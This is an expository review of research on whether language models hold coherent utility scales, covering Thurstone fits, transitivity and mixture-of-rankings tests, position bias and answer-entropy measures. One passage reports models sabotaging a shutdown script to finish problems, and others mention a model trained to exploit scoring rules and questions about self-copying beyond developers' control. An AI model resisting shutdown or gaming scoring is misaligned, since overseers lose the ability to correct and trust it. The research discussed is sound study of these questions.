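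People who answer again immediately probably remember their first guess and stay close to it, which would explain why waiting helped. If a language model hasn't changed, a second run removes as much variance immediately as it would three weeks later.

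## Fitting one utility scale to a model's choices

Dividing errors into bias and variance requires a correct answer, and a question about what a model prefers doesn't have one. Researchers can still ask whether a single utility scale, with random noise added, accounts for all of a model's choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and concluded that larger models have more coherent value systems.

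### From A-or-B answers to a utility scale

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt described two outcomes and asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as a reply. In most experiments the researchers ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They also presented each pair in the reverse order and combined the answers, so the result for each pair is the share of answers that chose one outcome, such as 15 out of 20.

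They then fitted Thurstone's model to these shares. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and its own spread $\sigma_x$, and the model predicts that $x$ beats $y$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, the fraction is 0.6 and the predicted share is 73%. The fitting program adjusts all the averages and spreads until the predictions come as close as possible to the observed shares.

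With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so testing them all is impractical. The procedure starts with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fits a first scale. It then picks new pairs of outcomes that have similar fitted averages and have appeared in few comparisons, asks the model to choose between them, and fits the scale again. It repeats these steps for a set number of rounds.

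Having a separate noise spread for each option makes this model more flexible than the Boltzmann choice rule, which gives every option noise of the same size. Unlike the Boltzmann rule, this model can produce choice probabilities that violate strong stochastic transitivity.

### What a good fit means

Mazeika and colleagues tested how accurately the scale predicted which of two outcomes a model would choose more often. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. If each pair had a firm winner picked at random, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, so the large models' choices were well ordered.

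This kind of accuracy tests the order of the utilities much more than the noise. If the scale predicts that the model will pick an outcome 55% of the time and the model picks it 95% of the time, the prediction counts as correct, although the assumed error rate is badly wrong. An agent that always follows one ranking would score 100%, even though its choices contain no noise.

Larger models are more decisive, with fewer pairs of outcomes that are close in preference, and this may also explain some of the improvement with size. When two outcomes are close, the less preferred one can win a majority by chance, and even a perfect scale would predict that result incorrectly.

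Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions, adding typing errors, relabelling the options or placing the questions inside long software logs. The fitted utilities correlated highly across these versions. But a correlation across such varied outcomes mostly reflects the large differences in utility. A devastating asteroid impact will rank far below a gift of $500,000 under any wording, so the correlation can stay high even if many outcomes with similar utilities swap ranks.

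Models look less consistent on survey questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models 180 questions about public opinion at a temperature of zero. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted answers on a scale from 0 to 1 by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Both findings can be right, because reformatting can change many individual answers and still leave a broad ranking intact.

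### Why indifference looks like noise

When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to pick "A" whichever outcome "A" stood for, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no neutral answer. In their example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but it always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Combining the two orders turns "always A" into a 50/50 split, which made the utility scale fit better across many models.

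A small constant bias towards "A" would explain the same results. Suppose the bias adds $\delta$ to the value of whichever option comes first:

$$P(\text{first option}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b(u_{\text{first}}-u_{\text{second}})-\delta\big)}$$

With $\delta=2$ and equal utilities, the model picks "A" 88% of the time in either order. If $b$ times the utility gap is 4, it picks the better option 99.8% of the time when that option comes first and 88% when it comes second. The bias therefore determines only close choices, and combining the orders cancels most of it. A smaller change to the car example, such as adding $100 to the $3,000, would help distinguish the explanations. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, the extra $100 should make it choose the money in both orders, but a strong bias towards "A" could still outweigh the $100.

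Indifference doesn't always produce a 50/50 split, either. An agent that doesn't care which of two countries receives help still has to name one, and it may settle the choice by something unrelated to value. Here is what an experimenter would see for countries $x$ and $y$, if $x$ comes first in the alphabet:

| How the agent settles the choice | Picks $x$ when listed first | Picks $x$ when listed second | Combined share | Apparent preference |
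|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% | None |
| Leans towards the alphabet | 70% | 70% | 70% | Weak, with noise |
| Always follows the alphabet | 100% | 100% | 100% | Strong |

The agent in the last row would produce no cycles, and a utility scale could predict its choices perfectly. The agent in the third row would look like a noisy chooser with a real preference for $x$. More runs would make both estimates more precise without correcting either.

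Khan and colleagues tested this possibility by adding an option to express indifference, and the main findings they tried to replicate from Mazeika and colleagues disappeared. Graham and colleagues report that GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison, and suggest that weak associations with country names may have determined some of the original choices.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They point out that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, yet show a consistent pattern when forced to choose. Training could well have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer about human lives, whatever it would choose if forced. But if the pattern appears only when the model can't give a neutral answer, it is poor evidence of a goal the model would pursue in other settings.

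It matters how strong the pattern is, and the most widely discussed results can make it look stronger than it is. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To obtain such rates, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people from each group:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + c$$

If both countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate is $\exp\big((c_1-c_2)/a\big)$. For example, if $a$ is 0.2 and $c_1-c_2$ is 0.46, the exchange rate is 10. But if $\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$ is 1, the model would choose the favoured country only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. These values are invented, but they show that a slight preference can produce a large exchange rate if the model responds only weakly to the number of lives.

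### Improving an option the model already preferred

A useful utility scale should also predict choices about new options. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the seven-step "ladder" was in the right order. The researchers kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

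Every version then competed against the same 30 other statements, with ten trials in each order at a temperature of zero. For each ladder and statement, this gave seven win rates, which should never fall as the version improves. A curve that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 overall still fails if it dips once from 0.50 to 0.45. The table shows nine of the 16 configurations.

| Model | Reasoning | Versions ordered correctly when compared directly | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
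|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base | Off | Not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |

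The models could nearly always tell which of two versions was better. Yet the better version often lost more comparisons with an unrelated statement than the worse one did. Sampling noise probably explains little of this, because repeated answers at a temperature of zero are mostly identical, and Ajayi and colleagues report that the observed win rates were mostly close to 0 or 1. Noise would matter more if win rates were near 50%. With 20 independent answers per version, for example, true win rates of 50% and 55% would appear in the wrong order about a third of the time.

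The pass rates are a doubtful way to rank the models. A curve passes if it never falls, so a model that completely ignored the quality of the version would produce flat curves and pass every time. In the table, the models with the most passing curves tend to have the fewest significant trends, and Opus 4.6's average curves were noticeably flat. The researchers scored the GLM base model by its token probabilities instead of repeated answers, so even a tiny dip made its curves fail, even though a smooth rising line fitted them better than it fitted those of most other models.

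Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge with scale, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4. That comparison covers three sizes in one family, and the developer may have trained the small models on the outputs of larger ones. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points for the GPT-5.4 models, but the GLM-4.5 hybrid model's rate was 9 points lower with reasoning.

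They also argue that noise alone would affect every subject equally, whereas models failed far more often on personal freedom than on the survival of species. Under the Boltzmann rule, errors are more common when the options are close in value, so noise wouldn't necessarily produce equal failure rates. The comparison also depends on only three ladders about personal freedom and four about life and species.

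Their data partly support Mazeika and colleagues. For each ladder, a regression used the version's position and the identity of the competing statement to predict held-out choices. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the regression gave the first a higher probability 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% after the researchers shuffled the positions. So the choices follow a rough scale, even though small improvements often have the wrong effect.

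### Offering a model the outcomes it prefers

People usually work harder for outcomes they value. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this effect in seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. These utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, so the preferences were coherent by the usual measure.

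The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was the best. The researchers ran the prompts in matched pairs, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other with an outcome from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

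| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the work from the first |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome, low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit request for great effort, no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could produce differences in quality and that the judges could detect them. Larger utility gaps did not have larger effects, and letting the models reason on the essay task didn't help. Preferred outcomes also didn't improve the work compared with the standard prompt. The models were not already doing their best with that prompt, since the effort instruction had easily beaten it.

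The preferences could still be meaningful despite these results. A model may treat the sponsor's promise as part of a fictional exercise, or training may have taught it to respond to instructions about quality but not to rewards. Harmful outcomes did affect the work, but training against harmful requests could explain this without utilities. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

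Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. This is evidence that the scale predicts other statements of preference. But in this competition, it would have been no better than chance at predicting how well a model worked for different causes.

### Reading utilities from token scores

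When a model answers with one letter, researchers who can see its token scores can calculate its choice probabilities without repeated runs. Buchanan and Foster (2026) do this for open models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The softmax has the same form as Luce's rule, so the noise in a one-token choice is exactly the kind that the Boltzmann rule assumes. But the scores may not behave like utilities.

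Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. One option might return 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. If utility is the expected return minus $\gamma$ times the variance, these options are worth $0.05-0.01\gamma$ and $0.12-0.04\gamma$, so an agent prefers the safer one when $\gamma$ is above about 2.3. By varying the returns and risks, they could estimate how strongly each model avoided risk.

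All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, changed smoothly with risk and return, and favoured investments that were better on both. The models did worst on two other tests. One checks whether they give identical options equal probability, and an option's position in the list sometimes changed the result. The other adds a third investment clearly worse than one of the original two, which should not change the odds between those two.

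The last test can fail even though the softmax satisfies Luce's axiom, because the softmax guarantees the axiom only while the scores stay fixed. Adding an investment changes the prompt, so the model computes new scores for A and B. Suppose the gap between them grows from 1 to 2 at a temperature of 1. The probability of A rises from 73% to 88%, but A remains the favourite. If the gap instead changes from 0.2 to −0.3, the probability of A falls from 55% to 43% and B becomes the favourite. Buchanan and Foster similarly found that the order of a model's preferences was fairly stable but their strength was not, and that this instability in strength became visible only near indifference.

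The rationality constant $b$ can change with the list of options even when the temperature doesn't. The experiment is weaker evidence about models that reason before answering, because it studies a single token. But it shows that the failure comes from scores that change with irrelevant text, not from the shape of the random noise.

### Questions that leave less room for indifference

If indifference causes much of the variation, answers should vary less on questions where the answer clearly matters. Graham and colleagues, who found the problem with one-letter answers when they re-analysed error-incoherence, built their main experiment around this idea. They also tried to exclude ambiguity. When a question has several reasonable interpretations, a coherent agent can give opposite answers because it interprets the question differently each time.

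One example of ambiguity comes from a study in which models had to solve a series of problems and also allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that this behaviour mostly disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. An observer who treated the variation in the original results as noise around one goal would have missed that the instructions conflicted.

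Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, what tools the model has, and what it would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. The models could reason first and answer in their own words, so a model with no preference could say so, and saying so every time counted as one position.

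Each model answered every question 20 times, mostly at default settings. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the 20 answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups if no single agent could sincerely hold both positions. The researchers calculated the answer entropy from these groups, which is 0.20 nats if 19 answers agree and one contradicts them.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06 nats of entropy per question. A model would reach that average if one of its 20 answers disagreed with the rest on 30% of the questions and all 20 agreed on the others. Each model took the same position in all its answers on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

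Versions of GPT-4.1 with additional training on narrow material were usually much less consistent. The one trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. Another model had learned facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often answered "Who are you?" with something like "The chancellor of Germany", but was equally likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" The model seems to bring up Hitler in unrelated answers rather than hold a stable persona.

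Lost ability may explain part of the inconsistency. Scores on school-level maths fell from 94% to 78% for the insecure-code model and to 74% for a model trained to exploit scoring rules. But the model trained on the Hitler material scored 95%, so a model can become inconsistent without getting worse at maths. Adding reasoning to the training examples reduced the entropy of these three models by 0.16 to 0.33 nats. For two other models, trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in ordinary examples restored their original consistency.

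The low figure for ordinary models is compatible with the Boltzmann rule, which predicts little variation when one answer is much better than the others. It isn't a strong test of the rule, because the researchers deliberately chose questions with a large gap between the best answer and the rest, and did not measure how variation changes as that gap shrinks. They also acknowledge that the answers they consider clearly best are often the ones developers train models to give. A model could therefore answer these questions consistently and still have unstable preferences on subjects where its training didn't teach it what to prefer.

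### How far to trust the judge model

All of these entropy figures depend on Claude Opus 4.8's decisions about which answers conflict. Graham and colleagues had it sort all 5,075 sets of answers three times in shuffled order. Its passes agreed 92% of the time about whether a set contained one position or several. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also matched Opus's verdict on 92% of the sets.

The remaining 8% matters when comparing ordinary models, because several of them held more than one position on only a small share of questions, but it matters much less for the insecure-code model. The entropy of a set typically varied by 0.04 nats between passes, far less than the difference between 0.06 and 0.89.

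The judges could agree repeatedly and still share a bias, because Anthropic made both of them and six of the sixteen ordinary models. To check for shared mistakes, the researchers made 87 artificial sets of answers with known groupings, including some with one contradictory answer among 20. Opus 4.8 sorted every set correctly, but these sets were probably easier than real answers, which can contradict each other in some details and agree in others.

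The researchers also grouped the answers with a program that measures similarity of meaning. It split 95% of the sets that the judge had split. But it averaged 6.3 groups per set, compared with the judge's 1.5, so it would have split many sets whether or not they contained a contradiction.

Some answers also don't fit neatly into separate groups. "It depends on the circumstances" may be compatible with both "yes" and "no", which contradict each other. The judge has to group it with one of them or on its own, and the entropy depends on this choice. Having people sort a sample of the real answers would give a better idea of how often this happens.

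## Testing whether noise around one ranking explains the contradictions

Researchers who fit a utility scale usually assume that the model has one ranking of the outcomes and that noise sometimes reverses a choice. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, noise may have reversed one of the choices, or the model may have no single ranking. To find out which, researchers repeat each comparison and test whether the choice rates are consistent with one ranking plus noise. There are several such tests, and an agent can pass some and fail others.

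### Four conditions on choice rates

Let $P_{AB}$ be the share of runs in which an agent chooses A over B. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Three conditions then limit how often A can beat C:

$$\text{weak: } P_{AC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{moderate: } P_{AC} \ge \min(P_{AB},P_{BC}) \qquad \text{strong: } P_{AC} \ge \max(P_{AB},P_{BC})$$

If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 50% of the time under the weak condition, 60% under the moderate one and 80% under the strong one. The Boltzmann choice rule implies the strong condition, known as strong stochastic transitivity. The weak condition is much more general. *Identifying nontransitive preferences* points out that an agent with fixed utilities can never break it if the noise on each pair is symmetric.

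A mixture of rankings has to meet a different condition. Any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. So C can't beat A more often than B beats A and C beats B combined, which is equivalent to

$$P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC} \le 1$$

The same must hold however the three options are labelled. This is the only condition a mixture has to meet when there are up to five options, but with six or more it must meet others too.

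Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with a student who lets his adviser choose between two of three meeting places. She always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day. Her ranking is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over a term, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her majority choices form a cycle, which violates even the weak condition, although she followed a consistent ranking every day.

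Suppose another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce these rates, even though they look more orderly. A mixture would let C beat A in at most 10% + 10% = 20% of choices, but here C beats A in 40%.

| Agent | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
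| Boltzmann chooser with equal utility gaps | 70% | 70% | 84% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| ABC, BCA and CAB in equal shares | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Second adviser | 90% | 90% | 60% | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Scores 2, 1 and 0, with noise only on C | 100% | 54% | 58% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Every Boltzmann chooser passes the mixture test. Each draw of the random disturbances behind Luce's rule, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also uses, ranks all the options, so the resulting choices are a mixture of rankings. Passing the test is therefore no evidence against one stable scale, but failing it rules out a Boltzmann chooser with fixed utilities.

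The agent with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C follows Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each option, as in the fits by Mazeika and colleagues. A and B have no noise, and C's noise has a standard deviation of 10. So A always beats B, B beats C with probability $\Phi(1/10) = 0.54$, and A beats C with probability $\Phi(2/10) = 0.58$. The agent breaks the strong condition even though its scores never change. A violation of strong transitivity therefore rules out only the fixed-score models in which every option has the same kind of noise.

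### How people do on these tests

People often break the strong condition too. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an old example about a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. When the shop owner brings out a second bicycle that also has a bell, the child immediately prefers it to the plain one but still can't choose between it and the pony. The bicycles are easy to compare because they are alike in every other way.

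In an experiment that He and Natenzon cite, Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates correctly picked a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% when it had a different shape. The two smaller rectangles had the same area, and inmates comparing them chose each half the time. These rates break the strong condition but meet the moderate one.

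He and Natenzon prove that a set of choice rates meets the moderate condition exactly when this formula can produce it:

$$P_{AB} = F\!\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{d_{AB}}\right)$$

$F$ is an increasing function, and $d_{AB}$ is a distance that grows as the options become more different. Such an agent has one utility scale but no single rationality constant, because $1/d_{AB}$ replaces $b$ and varies from pair to pair.

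People do better on the mixture test. Regenwetter and colleagues re-analysed choices from Amos Tversky's 1969 study of intransitive preferences and from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. In Tversky's main experiment, each person chose 20 times between each pair from a set of five gambles, with other questions in between. Violations of the mixture condition appeared at about the 5% rate expected by chance from the statistical test, even though some of the experiments used options designed to produce intransitive choices.

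They also warn against measuring inconsistency by counting cycles. Suppose someone ranks 102 options consistently, from 101 at the top to 0 at the bottom, with one exception. If the exception is that option 0 beats option 2, there is one cycle, but if option 0 beats option 101, there are 100, one for each option in between. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object on similar grounds to that paper's numerical index of intransitivity, which they say has no basis in a model of choice.

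Choices can also vary a great deal without being intransitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making* applies the mixture test to 15 repeated choices per pair and reports this pattern in people with damage to part of the frontal lobe.

### Strong transitivity in seven open models

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to say which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each task has 1,225 pairs of items and 19,600 groups of three.

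For every group of three, Chawla and colleagues calculated how far the rate for A over C fell short of the strong condition. Rates of 70%, 70% and 55% give a shortfall of 0.15, and a shortfall can't be negative. Chance produces some shortfalls even when the true rates have none. To estimate how many, they fitted a rising curve that predicts each pair's choice rate from the difference between the two items' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it.

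The models' average shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. They were still larger when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and option order separately, but the excess varied widely. The median excess across those combinations was 0.09 for OLMo 3 on the self-driving dilemmas and only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations. With so many comparisons, even a negligible departure from one ranking can be statistically significant.

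Unequal noise could explain some of these violations, but not all. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. These preferences form a cycle, so they break the weak condition as well.

The option labels could also have produced cycles. The published procedure draws two random letters for each pair of items and uses them in all of that pair's runs. Suppose a model is indifferent among three jokes, A, B and C, but prefers some letters to others. If the letters happen to favour joke A over B, B over C and C over A, the model will produce a cycle however many times it answers. The simulations include only sampling noise, so this cycle would count as evidence against a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues mention that the test could be repeated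 with fixed labels, but they concentrated on wording and order.

### What the mixture model adds

To see whether several rankings fit better than one, Chawla and colleagues modelled each language model as a mixture of up to five Boltzmann choosers. Each comparison uses chooser $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. That chooser tosses a coin with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows its own scores $\theta$:

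$$P_{AB} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+\exp(-(\theta_{Ak}-\theta_{Bk}))}\right]$$

They held out all the choices about some pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and used it to predict the choice rates for the held-out pairs. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Boltzmann chooser. The improvement was largest for half-lives and self-driving dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

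The effective number of components, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k\ln\pi_k)$, summarizes the weights. It is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. For human answers to the self-driving dilemmas, the weights were about 59%, 26% and 15%, so the effective number was 2.57. The largest human component tended to spare children and pregnant women, and the next largest tended to spare doctors and executives.

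The human figure, 2.57, comes from the pooled choices of many people. Each person could have followed one ranking perfectly, with different people following different rankings. So the figure describes disagreement among people and can't be compared with the 3.86 for GPT-OSS, which comes from repeated answers by one model.

In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number of rankings was 1.00, so the fitted mixture was one noisy ranking. Strong transitivity failed in those cases too. For Gemma 4 on half-lives, for example, the excess shortfall was 0.03. The cause may be the labels or noise that differs between pairs. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise can look like several rankings, but they did not compare the mixture with a single scale whose noise varies from pair to pair.

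A model can also have several components without having several sets of values. A version of DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41% and 41st in the largest component. This split presumably reflects uncertainty about Denver's size, but an observer who saw only the model's choices might mistake it for two competing goals.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

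In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models on violations of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. A prompt might ask whether it is morally worse for a woman to throw her cat across the room or for an employee to joke to competitors about his company's bad year. The researchers used six sets of violations, in decreasing order of severity. Each set had one violation of each principle, which gives 21 pairs. They presented each set in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models.

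The models had to answer "1" or "2", and the researchers read the probabilities of those two tokens directly. They then checked whether each set fitted a single weak ranking (the higher principle wins at least half the time), a single decisive ranking (it wins at least 90% of the time), or a mixture of rankings.

| Model | Weak ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
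| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

Weak rankings appeared in 60% of sets, far more than chance would produce. If the winner of each pair were random, only 0.24% of sets would form a ranking.

All 13 sets that fitted a mixture also fitted a weak ranking. Another 23 fitted a weak ranking but no mixture, and 24 fitted neither. Wasson and colleagues conclude that where the choices are transitive, a single ranking usually explains them. But the 47 sets that failed the mixture test can't come from fixed utilities with Boltzmann noise, because every Boltzmann chooser passes that test. In 23 of those sets, the order of the principles was consistent, but the choice rates didn't fit the usual error model.

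Reversing which example came first also changed the ranking, or the groups of principles that broke transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%). That count includes small changes, such as a swap of sanctity and authority near the bottom of one GPT-5.2 ranking, as well as large ones, such as physical care falling from first place to sixth in one of Grok's sets. Only GPT-5.2 gave the same complete ranking in both orders, and it did so in two of its six sets.

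A transitivity test that uses only one presentation order can miss position bias entirely. Suppose a model always answers "1", and the program always lists A before B and C, and B before C. The model will choose A over B, B over C and A over C every time, which passes the test as a consistent ranking. If the program reverses the order within each pair, the model's choices will be just as consistent, but they will rank C first and A last.

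### Rankings that appear only in the average

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choice rates over its 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a weak ranking and a mixture. All four models ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad, as most people do. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its individual sets did.

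An example with three options shows how this can happen:

| Choices | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak ranking | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 80% | 100% | 70% | A, B, C | Fail |
| Another set | 10% | 20% | 40% | C, B, A | Fail |
| Average | 45% | 60% | 55% | B, A, C | Pass |

Neither set puts B first, but the average does. Averaging sets that fail the mixture test can produce a pass, but averaging sets that all pass never produces a failure, because an average of several mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings. However, averaging can either create or destroy a weak ranking.

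Wasson and colleagues say that the averaged rankings matched none of the separate ones. This is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but their detailed results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking did match one of its separate rankings in both presentation orders of the fourth set.

Whether averaging is reasonable depends on what differs between the sets. Averaging over presentation orders cancels a preference for the first or second position, which is why Mazeika and colleagues did it. But averaging over different examples combines answers to different questions. A model may reasonably rate cruelty to a cat as worse than cheating in a marathon, and a different kind of cheating as worse than a milder act of cruelty. Someone who pools these choices may infer a ranking of principles that the model did not follow in any of the situations.

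### Llama models and simple gambles

An earlier benchmark gave much more support to mixtures. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. The models chose between two gambles at a time from five sets of five gambles, including Tversky's set. In a typical pair, one gamble offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and the other an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The researchers varied the format of the prizes and probabilities in six ways and collected 60,000 one-token answers.

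Weak transitivity and the mixture condition were tested separately for each model, set and format, for a total of 600 tests. Only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, 10 of the mixture condition and one of weak transitivity. All 11 involved models with chat or instruction training, and 7 involved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Even so, the mixture was the better-supported account in most cases.

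That support is weaker than it looks, because the researchers pooled the two presentation orders before testing. A model that always chose "Gamble 1" would split its 20 answers on every pair 10–10, and a model that answered at random would average the same split.

Song and colleagues measured support with Bayes factors, which compare each condition with an account that allows any choice rates. For five options, about 5% of all possible combinations of rates satisfy the mixture condition and 12% satisfy weak transitivity. If a model with no preferences split its choices 10–10 on every pair, about 95% of the plausible combinations would satisfy the mixture condition. The test would then strongly favour a mixture of rankings, with a Bayes factor of roughly 0.95/0.05 = 19. The Bayes factor for weak transitivity would stay at 1, because either option in each pair could be the true favourite.

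The repeated answers were also not fully independent. The program reset its random number generator to one of ten starting values before each question, so it reused the same random numbers across questions. One starting value appears twice in the published list, so one answer in ten was probably a duplicate.

### Why the findings about mixtures differ

Chawla and colleagues and Wasson and colleagues can both be right, because the first group tested which of two models predicts choices better and the second tested whether any mixture fits exactly. Choice rates from a mixture of Boltzmann choosers always pass the mixture test, so if a language model's true rates fail it, no such mixture can reproduce them exactly, however many components it has. A mixture of several components may still fit the rates more closely than a single component does.

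The mixture test is also very strict when it uses exact probabilities. If a model always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only 95% of the time, no mixture fits. At least three of the sets in the moral experiment fitted a decisive ranking but failed the mixture test. With 20 sampled answers per pair, as in Tversky's experiment, researchers couldn't distinguish such rates from ones that pass. The high failure rate in models therefore doesn't show that people are more consistent. For a fairer comparison, researchers could draw 20 simulated answers per pair from each model's probabilities and apply the statistical test they use for people.

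Pooling choices probably explains more of the disagreement. A mixture of rankings fitted the moral choices in only 13 of 60 separate sets, but it fitted four of five models after averaging. The Llama benchmark tested only choices pooled across orders. Chawla and colleagues tested strong transitivity within each wording and order, but fitted their mixtures to choices pooled across all of them. If a model followed one ranking when told it was a comedian and another when not told this, fitting its pooled choices would require a mixture of two rankings, even if its ranking never changed under a fixed prompt. The second ranking would then reflect sensitivity to an irrelevant feature rather than a random draw between rankings.

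Temperature can also change the result of the mixture test. Suppose a model answers with a single token and chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 55% of the time at a temperature of 1:

| Temperature | A over B | B over C | A over C | $P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC}$ | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 55% | 0.85 | Pass |
| 0.5 | 84% | 84% | 60% | 1.09 | Fail |
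| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 88% | 1.12 | Fail |
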